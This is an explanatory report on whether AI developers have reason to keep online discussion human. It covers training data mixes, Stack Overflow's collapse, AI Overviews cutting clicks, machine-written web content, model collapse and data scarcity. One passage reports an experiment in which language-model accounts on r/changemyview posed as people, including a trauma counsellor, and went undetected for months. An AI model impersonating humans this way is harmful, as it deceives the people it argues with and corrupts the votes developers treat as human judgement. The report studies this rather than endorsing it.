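# Do AI developers have an incentive to keep the public web human? Training data, competition and short-term profit

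## What the public web supplies to AI developers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote for each other. Much of it comes from the public web, meaning pages that anyone can read without an account or payment and that crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) can copy. The products built from this text then change the web, because people who ask a chatbot have less reason to ask a forum, and machine-written posts appear among the human ones. Would a profit-seeking AI developer pay to keep online discussion human? Such spending is a form of stewardship, in which the developer pays now to keep a source of human writing productive later.

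An AI developer has a motive to keep the public web human, since it will want fresh text for its next model. But competitors can copy the same pages, the benefit comes years after the spending, and by then the developer may have other data. Whether the motive outweighs these drawbacks depends on what the web supplies and at what stage.

### Pretraining, later training and retrieval

Web text enters an AI system in pretraining, in the later stages of training, and when the finished product looks something up.

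In pretraining, a developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a model and adjusts it to predict each next one. Few developers publish what text they use, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Its paper *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, 76.1% of which came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts that archive at over 300 billion pages, growing by 3 to 5 billion a month, and notes that it omits pages behind a login, which excludes a lot of social media. The usable supply is much smaller than the page count. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion documents; filters for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

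The web's share of training data varies with what a model is for. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that roughly 80% of the data for a small open model came from the web. For Beam, a far larger model for coding and agent work, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 40% were web text, 35% code and 24% science and mathematics. The 40% probably understates the web's share, because Reflection separated mathematics, code and science pages from the rest of the same crawls and handled them separately. Reflection also used its English web text about one and a half times over, partly to have enough text for the full training run.

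Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this comes from discussion spaces (forums, question-and-answer sites, social networks). The EU's AI Act calls for developers to publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, licensed datasets, conversations that users let the company use, and synthetic text. It describes the crawled sites only by type, such as technical documentation and reference sites. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the research group AI Accountability Lab, reports that none of the many providers whose summaries it assessed names the specific websites it crawls. Estimates of what a forum is worth to a developer therefore have to come from experiments.

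After pretraining, developers train on much smaller and more selective datasets, where forum text matters more than its volume suggests. The "midtraining" stage of Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens, 5.9% of which were Reddit discussions rewritten by an OpenAI model as multiple-choice questions. In a trial run on half this Reddit material and half ordinary web text, the model scored 3 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than after a run on web text alone. Forum writing also influenced pretraining. Olmo 3's developers scored web pages for quality using a classifier trained on examples of good text, some of which came from ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language.

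A finished AI product can also search the web while it answers and place passages from live pages in the model's input, which is called retrieval. A developer that copied a forum for training in 2023 keeps the copy whatever happens to the forum, but a chatbot can retrieve information about last week's software release only if someone has written about it.

### What forums add to books and news

Books and news articles contain what their authors chose to explain, while a forum thread starts with someone who got stuck, so it records a gap in the existing documentation. The thread then takes roughly the form a chatbot developer wants, with a question, several attempts at an answer, corrections, and some sign of which attempt worked. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the asker can mark one answer as accepted, someone can offer and award a bounty of reputation points,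 and everyone else can vote. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) analyzes these signs separately.

Developers have used upvotes and accepted answers as training data for years. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic scored each answer on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. An accepted answer with seven upvotes scores 4, and an unaccepted answer with one upvote scores 1. Together they form a training pair, from which a "preference model" learns to rate the better answer higher. The developer can then use those ratings to guide a chatbot's training.

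Some forums supply better preference pairs than others. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same model separately on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. The Stack Exchange version scored highest on all five benchmarks, with 84.4 on RewardBench against 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. A version trained only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board still scored 83.3, which suggests that how a community votes matters more than what it discusses. The team then trained a model on about 15 million pairs, and adding it to their training pipeline improved results on internal evaluations by 4% to 8%. More data did not help on tests of subjective taste, however, and votes are a noisy measure of quality because early answers gain votes and acceptances just by being early.

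Not all forum text needs renewing. Vincent and Pham, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* (2026), separate a stable component of the data, such as English grammar, from an unstable one. A developer already has a copy of the stable part, so it can profit from stewardship only through the part that goes out of date. The size of that part varies a great deal between, say, a forum on a programming framework and one on Latin verse.

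### What a developer can do to the web, or for it

At least five decisions are in the developer's hands:

- How it crawls. Site owners state in a file called robots.txt which pages crawlers may fetch and how fast. Anthropic's summary has its crawler following these directives "where appropriate". Others are less careful: Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, cite a report that 30% of all scrapes violate them.
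- Whether its product answers or sends the user to a source. A chatbot can give a full answer without links, add links, or decline some questions and point to a forum. The more often users leave, the less of their time the product keeps.
- Whether it marks its output, for example with a watermark, a statistical pattern that a detector can recognise. Unmarked text mixes into sources that readers and crawlers take to be human, which is contamination.
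- Whether it runs automated accounts that post in discussion spaces, or lets its customers do so.
- Whether it pays the sites or the writers, through licences or in some other way.

In most of these cases, the option that is better for the forum loses the developer money or users immediately, while the benefit comes later and goes partly to other people. Economists have standard terms for both the delay and the benefit to others.

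### Public goods, externalities and discounting

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop people from using. An open forum thread comes close, since ten developers can train on it without using it up. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) instead treats online information as a common-pool resource, which overuse can ruin, like a fishery. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) calls data nonrival in principle but adds that contamination and overuse make it less useful later. The public-good and common-pool descriptions are compatible because copying a thread leaves it available to others, but a chatbot can reduce the number of visitors who would have written new threads.

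An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than whoever makes the choice. When a chatbot answers a programming question privately, the user saves time and the developer earns revenue, but nobody posts the public thread that would have helped later readers and other developers' models. Stewardship has a positive externality, because a developer that pays to keep a forum alive improves its rivals' training data as well as its own. The paying developer's capture share is the fraction of the total benefit that it receives itself.

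Discounting means giving later revenue less weight than revenue now. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight for one period of delay. Suppose that supporting a forum costs $10 million today and brings $15 million of extra revenue in five years. With a yearly factor of 0.95, that revenue is worth 15 × 0.95⁵, or about $11.6 million now, so the developer should spend the money. With a factor of 0.80, it is worth about $4.9 million, so the developer should not. If half of the $15 million goes to rivals, the developer's share is worth only about $5.8 million even with a factor of 0.95, and the developer should again decline.

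### From the paradox of reuse to the digital commons

The worry that products built on web content may draw readers away from its sources is older than chatbots. Around 2012 Google began to show panels of facts and direct answers beside its search results, many of them with text from Wikipedia. Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, described a "paradox of reuse" in his 2015 talk *The Sum of All Human Knowledge in the Age of Machines*. The paradox is that Wikipedia's content powers other technologies that reduce the need to visit Wikipedia.

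In *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017) found that the two sites depended on each other. They built a browser extension that silently removed Wikipedia material from Google's results. Twenty-two people from a university community used it for two to three weeks, and a larger group took part in an online laboratory study. When Wikipedia links were relevant, including them raised the rate at which people clicked on a result by about 80%, and Google was Wikipedia's main source of readers. But the information panels in Google's results, 60% of which carried Wikipedia text, reduced visits to Wikipedia. Some Wikipedians feared a "death spiral" in which fewer visitors meant fewer editors, then worse articles, then worse material for Google. The experiment supports only the first step, the drop in visits, because it did not measure edits. The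 Wikimedia Foundation's own figures from 2015 showed Google's share of its traffic rising slightly.

Search engines eased the problem by making links more prominent, but the early chatbots had no links. Within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Nicholas Vincent's blog post *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition* extended the paradox to language models, and to Stack Exchange and Reddit as well as Wikipedia. He reasoned that if one in a hundred people who searched for a programming answer used to become a contributor, an "answer engine" could reduce that number to zero, which would leave "no dataset for the next model".

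In March 2023 Huang and Siddarth generalised this argument. Their digital commons includes wikis, public code and discussion spaces such as Reddit, and they point out that developers use people's judgement there as well as their writing. OpenAI, for example, used Reddit "karma" scores to select pages for the dataset behind its GPT models. They expected generative AI to damage the commons in two ways: people would stop visiting and contributing, or withhold their work, and generated text of unknown quality would be added faster than anyone could write. They acknowledged that hardly anyone had studied these effects, and that AI tools might get more people to create things. They proposed collective remedies, including industry consortia and rules requiring companies to contribute good data, because solutions that rely on individual actors have a poor record with commons of any kind. If that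 record is a guide, a single developer's interest in the web will not be enough to protect it.

Since then, models have improved enormously while several of the sites they learned from have shrunk, which looks like evidence against the paradox. Vincent and Pham concede that the harm may not have shown up yet, but their main explanation is that useful records are now kept elsewhere. A programmer who fixes a bug with a coding agent leaves a transcript on the AI company's servers instead of a thread on Stack Overflow. The public still gets the value back through models that companies offer below cost. Vincent and Pham call these models "subsidized club goods" (a club good is one that many people can share but whose owner can exclude others), and the owner can raise the price or cut off access at any time. If private transcripts can replace forum threads as training data, a firm with plenty of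 them loses much less when a forum empties than a rival without them, and so has less incentive to protect it.

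## How AI products reduce and contaminate human discussion online

AI products erode online discussion in three ways. People ask chatbots questions they would once have posted (displacement), machine-written posts mix with human ones (contamination), and site owners block crawlers because they no longer get enough visitors in return (withdrawal). The evidence for displacement is by far the strongest, largely because anyone can count the questions posted on Stack Overflow.

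### Fewer questions

Stack Overflow was already shrinking when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so simply comparing posts before and after the release would overstate ChatGPT's effect. The early version of *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) therefore compares Stack Overflow with forums that ChatGPT had barely affected. These were its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then weaker at mathematics. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in posts on the comparison forums from the change on Stack Overflow over the same period. For example, if posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and by 10% on the other forums, about 20 percentage points of the fall could be attributed to ChatGPT.

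The early version estimated a 16% fall in weekly posts. The 2024 journal version put it at about a quarter within six months, according to *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026). Both estimates assume that Stack Overflow would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other forums, which nobody can check directly. The estimates are probably too low, because some Russian and Chinese programmers will have found a way to use ChatGPT and posted fewer questions on those forums, which narrows the gap. The fall was also larger for programming languages with more training data, where a chatbot is a better substitute, which is hard to explain if ChatGPT was not the cause.

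Nobody can repeat this comparison for later years, because capable chatbots have since spread to the comparison groups too. The remaining evidence is the raw question counts, which KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) takes from Stack Exchange's public database.

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
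| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The monthly count fell by nearly half in the almost nine years before ChatGPT, then by 99% in less than four. The site's moderators were quick to close questions as duplicates and its regulars were rough with beginners, which may explain why people left so readily once they had somewhere else to ask. Many programmers blame the decline on this treatment, but the site had long been known for it by 2022, so it cannot explain on its own why the decline became so much steeper.

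The counts exclude deleted questions, and they change depending on when the query is run. The count for July 2026 was 1,442 when PPC Land published *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* and 1,175 a few months later. The counts also cover only new questions. People may still be reading the roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers already on the site, and AI developers can still train on them.

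It matters to AI developers which questions disappeared from Stack Overflow. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to sort a sample of 54,600 questions by difficulty, from the two years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The losses among easier questions were concentrated in subjects that Stack Overflow had covered heavily before ChatGPT. Rare and new subjects gained share. For example, the tag for OpenAI's programming interface rose from 0.008% of questions to 0.150%.

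Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge "persists", but their figures are shares of a total that had collapsed. If their percentages, which come from questions about Python, held for all of Stack Overflow, the site received about 16,000 advanced questions in the month of ChatGPT's release and about 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of some 86%. Basic questions would have fallen from about 37,000 to 280. AI developers lose little when basic questions disappear, because their models can already answer them, but they would want the advanced questions for their next models.

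Studies differ on whether experts are leaving faster than other users. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors found similar falls among experienced and inexperienced users in the first six months. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Both findings could be right if experts stayed at first and then lost interest as questions became scarce.

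Some discussion spaces are more exposed than others. Han and colleagues cite earlier research that found no comparable decline on Reddit. People go to Reddit partly for the company of others with the same interest or problem, and a chatbot's answers don't provide that company.

### Fewer visits

In the paradox of reuse, a site first loses visits and can later lose contributors. Human page views on Wikipedia were roughly 8% lower in 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Wikimedia Foundation figures cited by Pew Research Center. The Foundation attributes the fall to generative AI, AI search summaries and social platforms.

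Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that unusually high traffic to Wikipedia around May 2025, which had seemed human, came from bots built to evade detection. The Wikimedia Foundation saw the decline in human visits only after it improved its bot detection and reclassified the traffic from March to August. Any count of human visits now depends on how well a site detects bots, and a site that detects them poorly will overestimate its human traffic.

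The 8% also reflects several causes. One is Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google began placing on its results pages in 2024. Researchers at the University of Washington estimated that these summaries cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, as Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. They had to compare English articles with the same articles in other languages, so anything else that affected only English readers in those months could distort the result. Google disputes the referral measure.

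A randomised experiment avoids that problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States in January 2026 and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension deleted every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The remaining 295 got Google's fully conversational AI Mode, but so many dropped out or found ways around it that their results are only suggestive. In the two main groups, over 95% of participants noticed no change or were unsure.

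Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose overview the extension had removed. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. On the other searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. People did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more often. Across all searches, overviews reduced clicks to outside sites by about 15%, and this loss will grow if Google shows them more often.

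The links inside the overviews did not make up for the loss. In a later summary with slightly revised figures (a 39.8% fall in clicks), Agarwal and Sen report that these links produced only about 8% of all clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that another panel, of 900 American adults, clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to an overview. The people in the experiment stayed no longer on the sites they reached, which does not support Google's argument that the remaining clicks are of higher quality.

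Removing the overviews did not make people any less satisfied with their searches, so Google might be able to help keep the web human by showing fewer of them, without disappointing users. Moving overviews lower on the page might also help, since only those at the very top affected clicks. But Google decides where each overview goes, and it may put them lower for questions where people would click through anyway, so moving them might achieve less than this result suggests.

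The experiment covered only desktop computers, lasted two weeks, and counted clicks to websites of every kind. It was too short to show whether people who stop visiting a forum also stop posting there. Individual publishers report larger losses, but these are harder to attribute to AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but that period began seven months before ChatGPT was released and two years before AI Overviews.

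### Lost knowledge or private knowledge

The fall in posts on Stack Overflow could reflect a loss of knowledge, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that it is equally consistent with people doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, where outsiders can't count it. They add that people who save time on easy questions may spend it on harder ones and publish what they learn. Post counts from a single site can't distinguish between these possibilities.

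Stack Overflow makes a similar argument in its reply to the figures, reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The company says its critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". In its 2026 survey, 64% of developers said they visited less often for simple questions, while some reported asking harder ones or coming to check what an AI had told them. The company has a commercial interest in this interpretation because it licenses its archive and sells software for managing knowledge inside companies. But its newest product for companies, Stack Internal, supports the view that knowledge is moving into private hands, since it collects what employees know and makes it available to their colleagues and AI agents but not to the public.

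Some of the lost posts were surely worth little, since the site closed so many questions as duplicates. But in a private chat, strangers can't object to an answer or add a note years later that the fix no longer works in the current version, as they can in a public thread. Even if no knowledge disappears, the move to private chats turns some of it from a public good into proprietary data that rivals cannot copy, which is a loss to everyone except the developer that holds the transcripts.

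### How much of the web is machine-written

Contamination is harder to measure because nobody can tell reliably who wrote a given page. Most estimates rely on a detector, which is a classifier trained on examples of human and generated text. It gives each page a score, and the researcher counts the pages above some threshold. A detector makes two kinds of error, flagging human text and missing machine text. If s is the true share of machine-written pages, p the rate of false alarms and m the rate of misses, then the flagged share f is

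f = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)p, so s = (f − p) / (1 − m − p).

Researchers can estimate p well by running the detector on pages from before ChatGPT, because people wrote nearly all of them. They have no comparable way to estimate m, because writers who edit or disguise generated text do not disclose that they have done so.

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff set two detectors to flag only 1% of older articles. The detectors then flagged over 5% of new English articles. The true share of generated articles was about 4% if the detectors missed none, and about 8% if they missed half.

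*More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), a study by the search-marketing firm Graphite, gives a much higher figure for the web in general. Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and classed about half of the newest ones as AI-written. The detector's false-positive rate of 4.2% hardly affects a share that large, but its miss rate is less reliable. Graphite measured it at 0.6% on articles it had generated itself with a single model, while real publishers use many models and edit the output. Common Crawl also lacks many of the sites that block crawlers, including large news publishers with paid writers, so the sample leans towards cheaply produced content.

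The amount of AI-generated text varies widely between discussion sites. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), Sun and colleagues ran a detector over about 2.4 million posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share flagged as AI-generated rose from about 2% to 37% on Medium, a blogging site, and from 2% to 39% on Quora, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. The January 2022 flags must be almost entirely false alarms, because ChatGPT did not exist yet, so the real increase on Reddit was little more than one percentage point. Reddit's volunteer moderators may partly explain the small increase, but the detector may also have missed some AI-generated text there, because short comments are harder to classify than essays. These figures are two years old, and the models used to write posts have improved a great deal since.

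A site that deletes every post an AI detector flags risks deleting human writing too. In an early test, Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, whose simpler vocabulary looked machine-made. Deleting posts on that basis would drive out real contributors. Stack Overflow banned generated posts within days of ChatGPT's release, but Han and colleagues describe the enforcement as imperfect, and a ban gives people who paste in chatbot answers a reason to hide it.

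Automated accounts go further than pasted answers because they pose as human participants. The best-documented case is an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. From late 2024 to early 2025, accounts run by language models posted well over a thousand comments, and some of the accounts posed as people with relevant personal experience, including a trauma counsellor. The forum's members did not expose them, and its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. Although one experiment cannot show how many such accounts exist, this one shows that members of a busy, heavily moderated forum can argue with machines for months without noticing, and that machine-written comments can receive the votes developers use as a measure of human judgement.

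AI tools can also contaminate human writing in a way that no detector would catch. In *Market Design for AI* (2026), Dai, Farboodi and colleagues model creators who use an AI tool while they write. The better the tool, the more they rely on it and the more alike their work becomes, and this work then becomes training data. People still supply new text, but it carries less new information. They call this a "curse of precision". The result is theoretical, and the size of the effect on the real web is unknown.

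### How sites withdraw from the public web

The mildest way for site owners to keep crawlers out is robots.txt, a file that can tell a particular crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, not to fetch any page. Crawlers can ignore this instruction, but the server, or a company that carries its traffic, can also block a crawler by identifying it from its name, address or behaviour and refusing to send the page. Since July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new sites. A login or paywall keeps out any crawler without an account, but also casual readers who might have become contributors.

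*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) tracked crawling restrictions across 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training datasets. One of the three was C4, a cleaned copy of Common Crawl pages from 2019. Between 2023 and 2024, new robots.txt rules disallowed crawling for about 5% of C4's text, and for 28% of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service, which few crawlers can read, forbade crawling for 45% of C4's text.

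Better sources are much more likely to block crawlers. A news site or large forum has more to lose from copying and more hope of being paid for a licence, while an abandoned blog has nobody to edit its robots.txt. The average quality of the pages that remain open can therefore fall even if nobody's writing gets worse. However, the audit recorded only what owners requested, so it doesn't show whether crawlers complied. Developers that already have C4 also lose only the permission to collect newer pages.

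Losing visitors to AI products makes site owners more likely to stop crawlers from copying their pages. For two decades, sites let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent visitors back. As those visits decline, owners lose less by refusing. Crawlers also add to the cost of keeping a site open. Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion views of Wikipedia by bots and other automated agents in 2025. Refusing Google is harder, because owners still want to appear in its ordinary search results. Agarwal and Sen warn that nobody knows how opting out of AI Overviews would affect a site's ranking. They also doubt that opting out would bring visitors back, since the overview would still appear with material from other sites.

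### What moderation can change

Contamination and displacement feed each other, and a model by Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, gives a way to follow the loop. It describes a shared archive, such as Wikipedia, with five quantities that change together: the size of the archive (K), its quality (q), the skill of the AI model trained on it, the skill of the people who use it (H), and the volume of questions people put to the AI (Q). The archive grows according to

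dK/dt = α_H·H + α_A·Q·g(a) − δK.

The first term is human writing, the second is AI writing that gets past the moderators, and the third is material that goes out of date. The coefficients α_H and α_A set how much people and machines each contribute. The gate g(a) is the fraction of AI text that moderators admit, and it rises with the accuracy a of that text:

g(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(a − a₀))).

Here a₀ is the accuracy at which half the AI text gets in, and κ sets how sharply the moderators distinguish accurate text from inaccurate text. Nettasinghe and Zhao give the medical database PubMed a strict gate (a₀ = 0.9, κ = 20) and the code-sharing site GitHub a looser one (a₀ = 0.6, κ = 8). With those settings, AI text that is 80% accurate gets into PubMed 12% of the time and into GitHub 83% of the time.

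When people write most of the archive, AI contributions make the archive and its users' skill grow faster than they would without AI, with a small loss of quality. Raising a₀ from 0.5 to 0.8 in this case improves the archive and the AI model trained on it, but leaves the archive smaller because the moderators reject most AI text. When machines contribute at ten times the human rate and people learn more from the AI than from the archive, the archive's quality falls, and the AI model gets worse because it trains on the archive. People also become less skilled and ask the AI more questions, which adds still more poor text to the archive.

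In a further simulation with the stricter gate, this collapse does not happen, but Nettasinghe and Zhao also changed how much people and machines contribute. The human contribution rate, α_H, rose from 0.05 to 0.25, and the machine rate, α_A, fell from 0.5 to 0.30, so people contributed five times as much as before and almost as much as the machines. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from the gate. A gate can also only keep bad text out, so a forum whose members have left will still be short of new human writing, however strict its moderators are.

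The model's gate also filters only AI text, and it does so by the text's actual accuracy. Real moderators have to guess whether a person or an AI wrote a post and whether it is accurate, so strict moderators will also reject some human posts. Stack Overflow had strict moderation for years, and many of its former users say they left because of it.

Nettasinghe and Zhao also fitted the growth equation to Wikipedia for the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after. The human coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.22, while the AI coefficient rose from practically zero to 0.96. These results are only indirect evidence that AI has taken over much of the writing, because nobody examined the text of any article. The fit uses only the numbers of new pages, active editors and page views, with page views standing in for the volume of questions put to AI. It therefore counts any growth that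 tracks page views more closely than it tracks the number of editors as AI writing, whatever its real source. The Brooks study's estimate that a few per cent of new articles are AI-generated is also imperfect, but it is based on the text of the articles.

Another simulation keeps the flood of AI text and the dependence on AI answers, but raises the AI model's rate of learning from user feedback from 0.03 in the earlier runs to 0.50. The quality of the archive still declines and people's skill stalls, but the AI model keeps improving because every question brings it more feedback. A developer in that position could see no sign of trouble in its own product even as the public archive decays.

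## What the loss of human text costs a developer

A developer that can no longer collect new human writing can either accept a worse model or get the missing information some other way. It should pay no more to prevent the loss than the cheaper of these options would cost. Early research on model collapse suggested that accepting a worse model would be ruinous. Later experiments suggested much less damage, because a developer can keep using the human text it already has. The cost of losing new human text then depends mostly on what the old text cannot contain.

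### How repeated sampling loses rare cases

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It can happen even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts about a piece of software, and one of them describes a rare fault. A model that learns the exact frequencies will mention the fault in 1 of every 1,000 posts it writes, on average. The developer now has the model write 1,000 posts and trains the next model on those alone. The chance that none of them mentions the fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the second model gives the fault a probability of zero, and so does every model after it. Even if the fault appears more than once, it can still vanish in a later round.

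The same arithmetic, carried over more generations, gives the chance that the fault has vanished:

| Original posts about the fault, out of 1,000 | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.2% | 3% |

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. Models therefore keep common knowledge for a long time and first lose unusual cases, which are a large part of what a forum adds to books and manuals.

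The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024). The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it rewrite the whole dataset by continuing each passage. They then trained the next model on the rewritten version, and so on. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting real text. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34, while models trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with churches, while the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the damage was minor.

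### Why keeping the old text limits the damage

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not throw away their old data when they collect more. They trained series of small models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on children's stories. When each round's generated stories replaced the previous ones, the models' error rose each round. When the researchers added the generated stories to the originals, the error stayed level or fell. The models still got worse when the researchers replaced the originals with a set of generated stories as large as the combined set, so the amount of text did not explain why keeping the originals had helped.

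To see why, suppose each model is a straight line fitted to data from the line before it. If each round's data replaces the old data, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so ten rounds produce ten times the error of one. If the new data is added to the old instead, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool, and its noise adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65 however many rounds follow.

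The "real" stories in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it tested the value of keeping an original dataset, whether or not humans wrote it. The protection was also weaker for images. A face generator's error still rose slowly, and its faces lost details such as glasses. More importantly for a developer, the data that the models had to reproduce never changed. Keeping text from 2022 in the training data stops a model from forgetting what that text covers, but doesn't teach it about 2026. A developer that already has the old text therefore doesn't need to protect today's forums to avoid collapse, but it could lose the new text that people would have written.

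Some theorists are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which making as little as 0.1% of the training data synthetic can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. The proof also relies on simplified models, and experiments with larger models have not confirmed it.

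### Experiments on mixed corpora

The largest of these experiments, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), trained over 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters. It mixed ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a model had rephrased, and textbook chapters that a model had written from scratch on topics taken from the web. It compared models trained on each mixture with models trained on web text alone, using their loss, which is the error a model makes in predicting text it has not seen.

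| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, at large data budgets |
| All rephrased | No faster |
| One third textbook, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbook, one third web | Worse |
| All textbook | Notably worse |

The best share of rephrased text in the training mixture settled at around 30%. A generator with 70 billion parameters produced no better training text than one with 8 billion, so a stronger model was no substitute for the web pages in the mixture.

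This is good news for a developer that rewrites text deliberately, but it is less informative about contamination. Kang and colleagues knew which text was synthetic and chose its style and share, whereas a developer that crawls the web doesn't know any of the three. Kang and colleagues also ran only one round of training, and their web text was unfiltered, which makes it easier to improve on.

*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) comes closer to the contamination case because it used no filtering or checking. It varied the synthetic share of the training data from 0 to 50% in models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The larger models could take about twice the synthetic share that the smaller ones could before suffering the same damage.

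For losses over several rounds, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov (2026), in *The Economics of Model Collapse*, offers a formula, fitted to ten generations of retraining on a web corpus:

ln(perplexity) = a + 0.181 · t · ρ²

Here t is the number of generations and ρ the synthetic share. After ten generations, a 10% share raises perplexity by about 2%, a 50% share by 57%, and a 90% share more than fourfold. The experiment needs independent replication, since the paper describes it in only a few lines and the coefficient almost exactly matches the author's prediction of 0.183. If the squared term is right, though, contamination will do a developer little harm until machine-written text makes up a large part of what passes its filters.

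A developer that watches only its average benchmark scores would underestimate the harm from losing human text, because averages can hide the first losses. In *Characterizing Model Behavior*, the models' confidence stopped matching their accuracy one or two rounds before accuracy fell. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), models trained further on synthetic biographies linked occupations more strongly to gender before the usual signs of collapse appeared.

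### How much public text is left

Keeping the old text is not enough if training runs outgrow it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), published by the research group Epoch AI, is still the standard estimate of the supply. It puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The AI Index Report for 2026 repeats that range, according to Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter*.

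Villalobos and colleagues started from about 250 billion pages in Google's index, with roughly 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, and arrived at 510 trillion tokens after allowing for uncertainty. They assumed that 10% to 40% of this text, once free of duplicates, was good enough to train on, and that a developer could multiply its effective size by three to five by repeating it. The largest datasets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would pass 300 trillion in 2028, which is also the forecast's median date.

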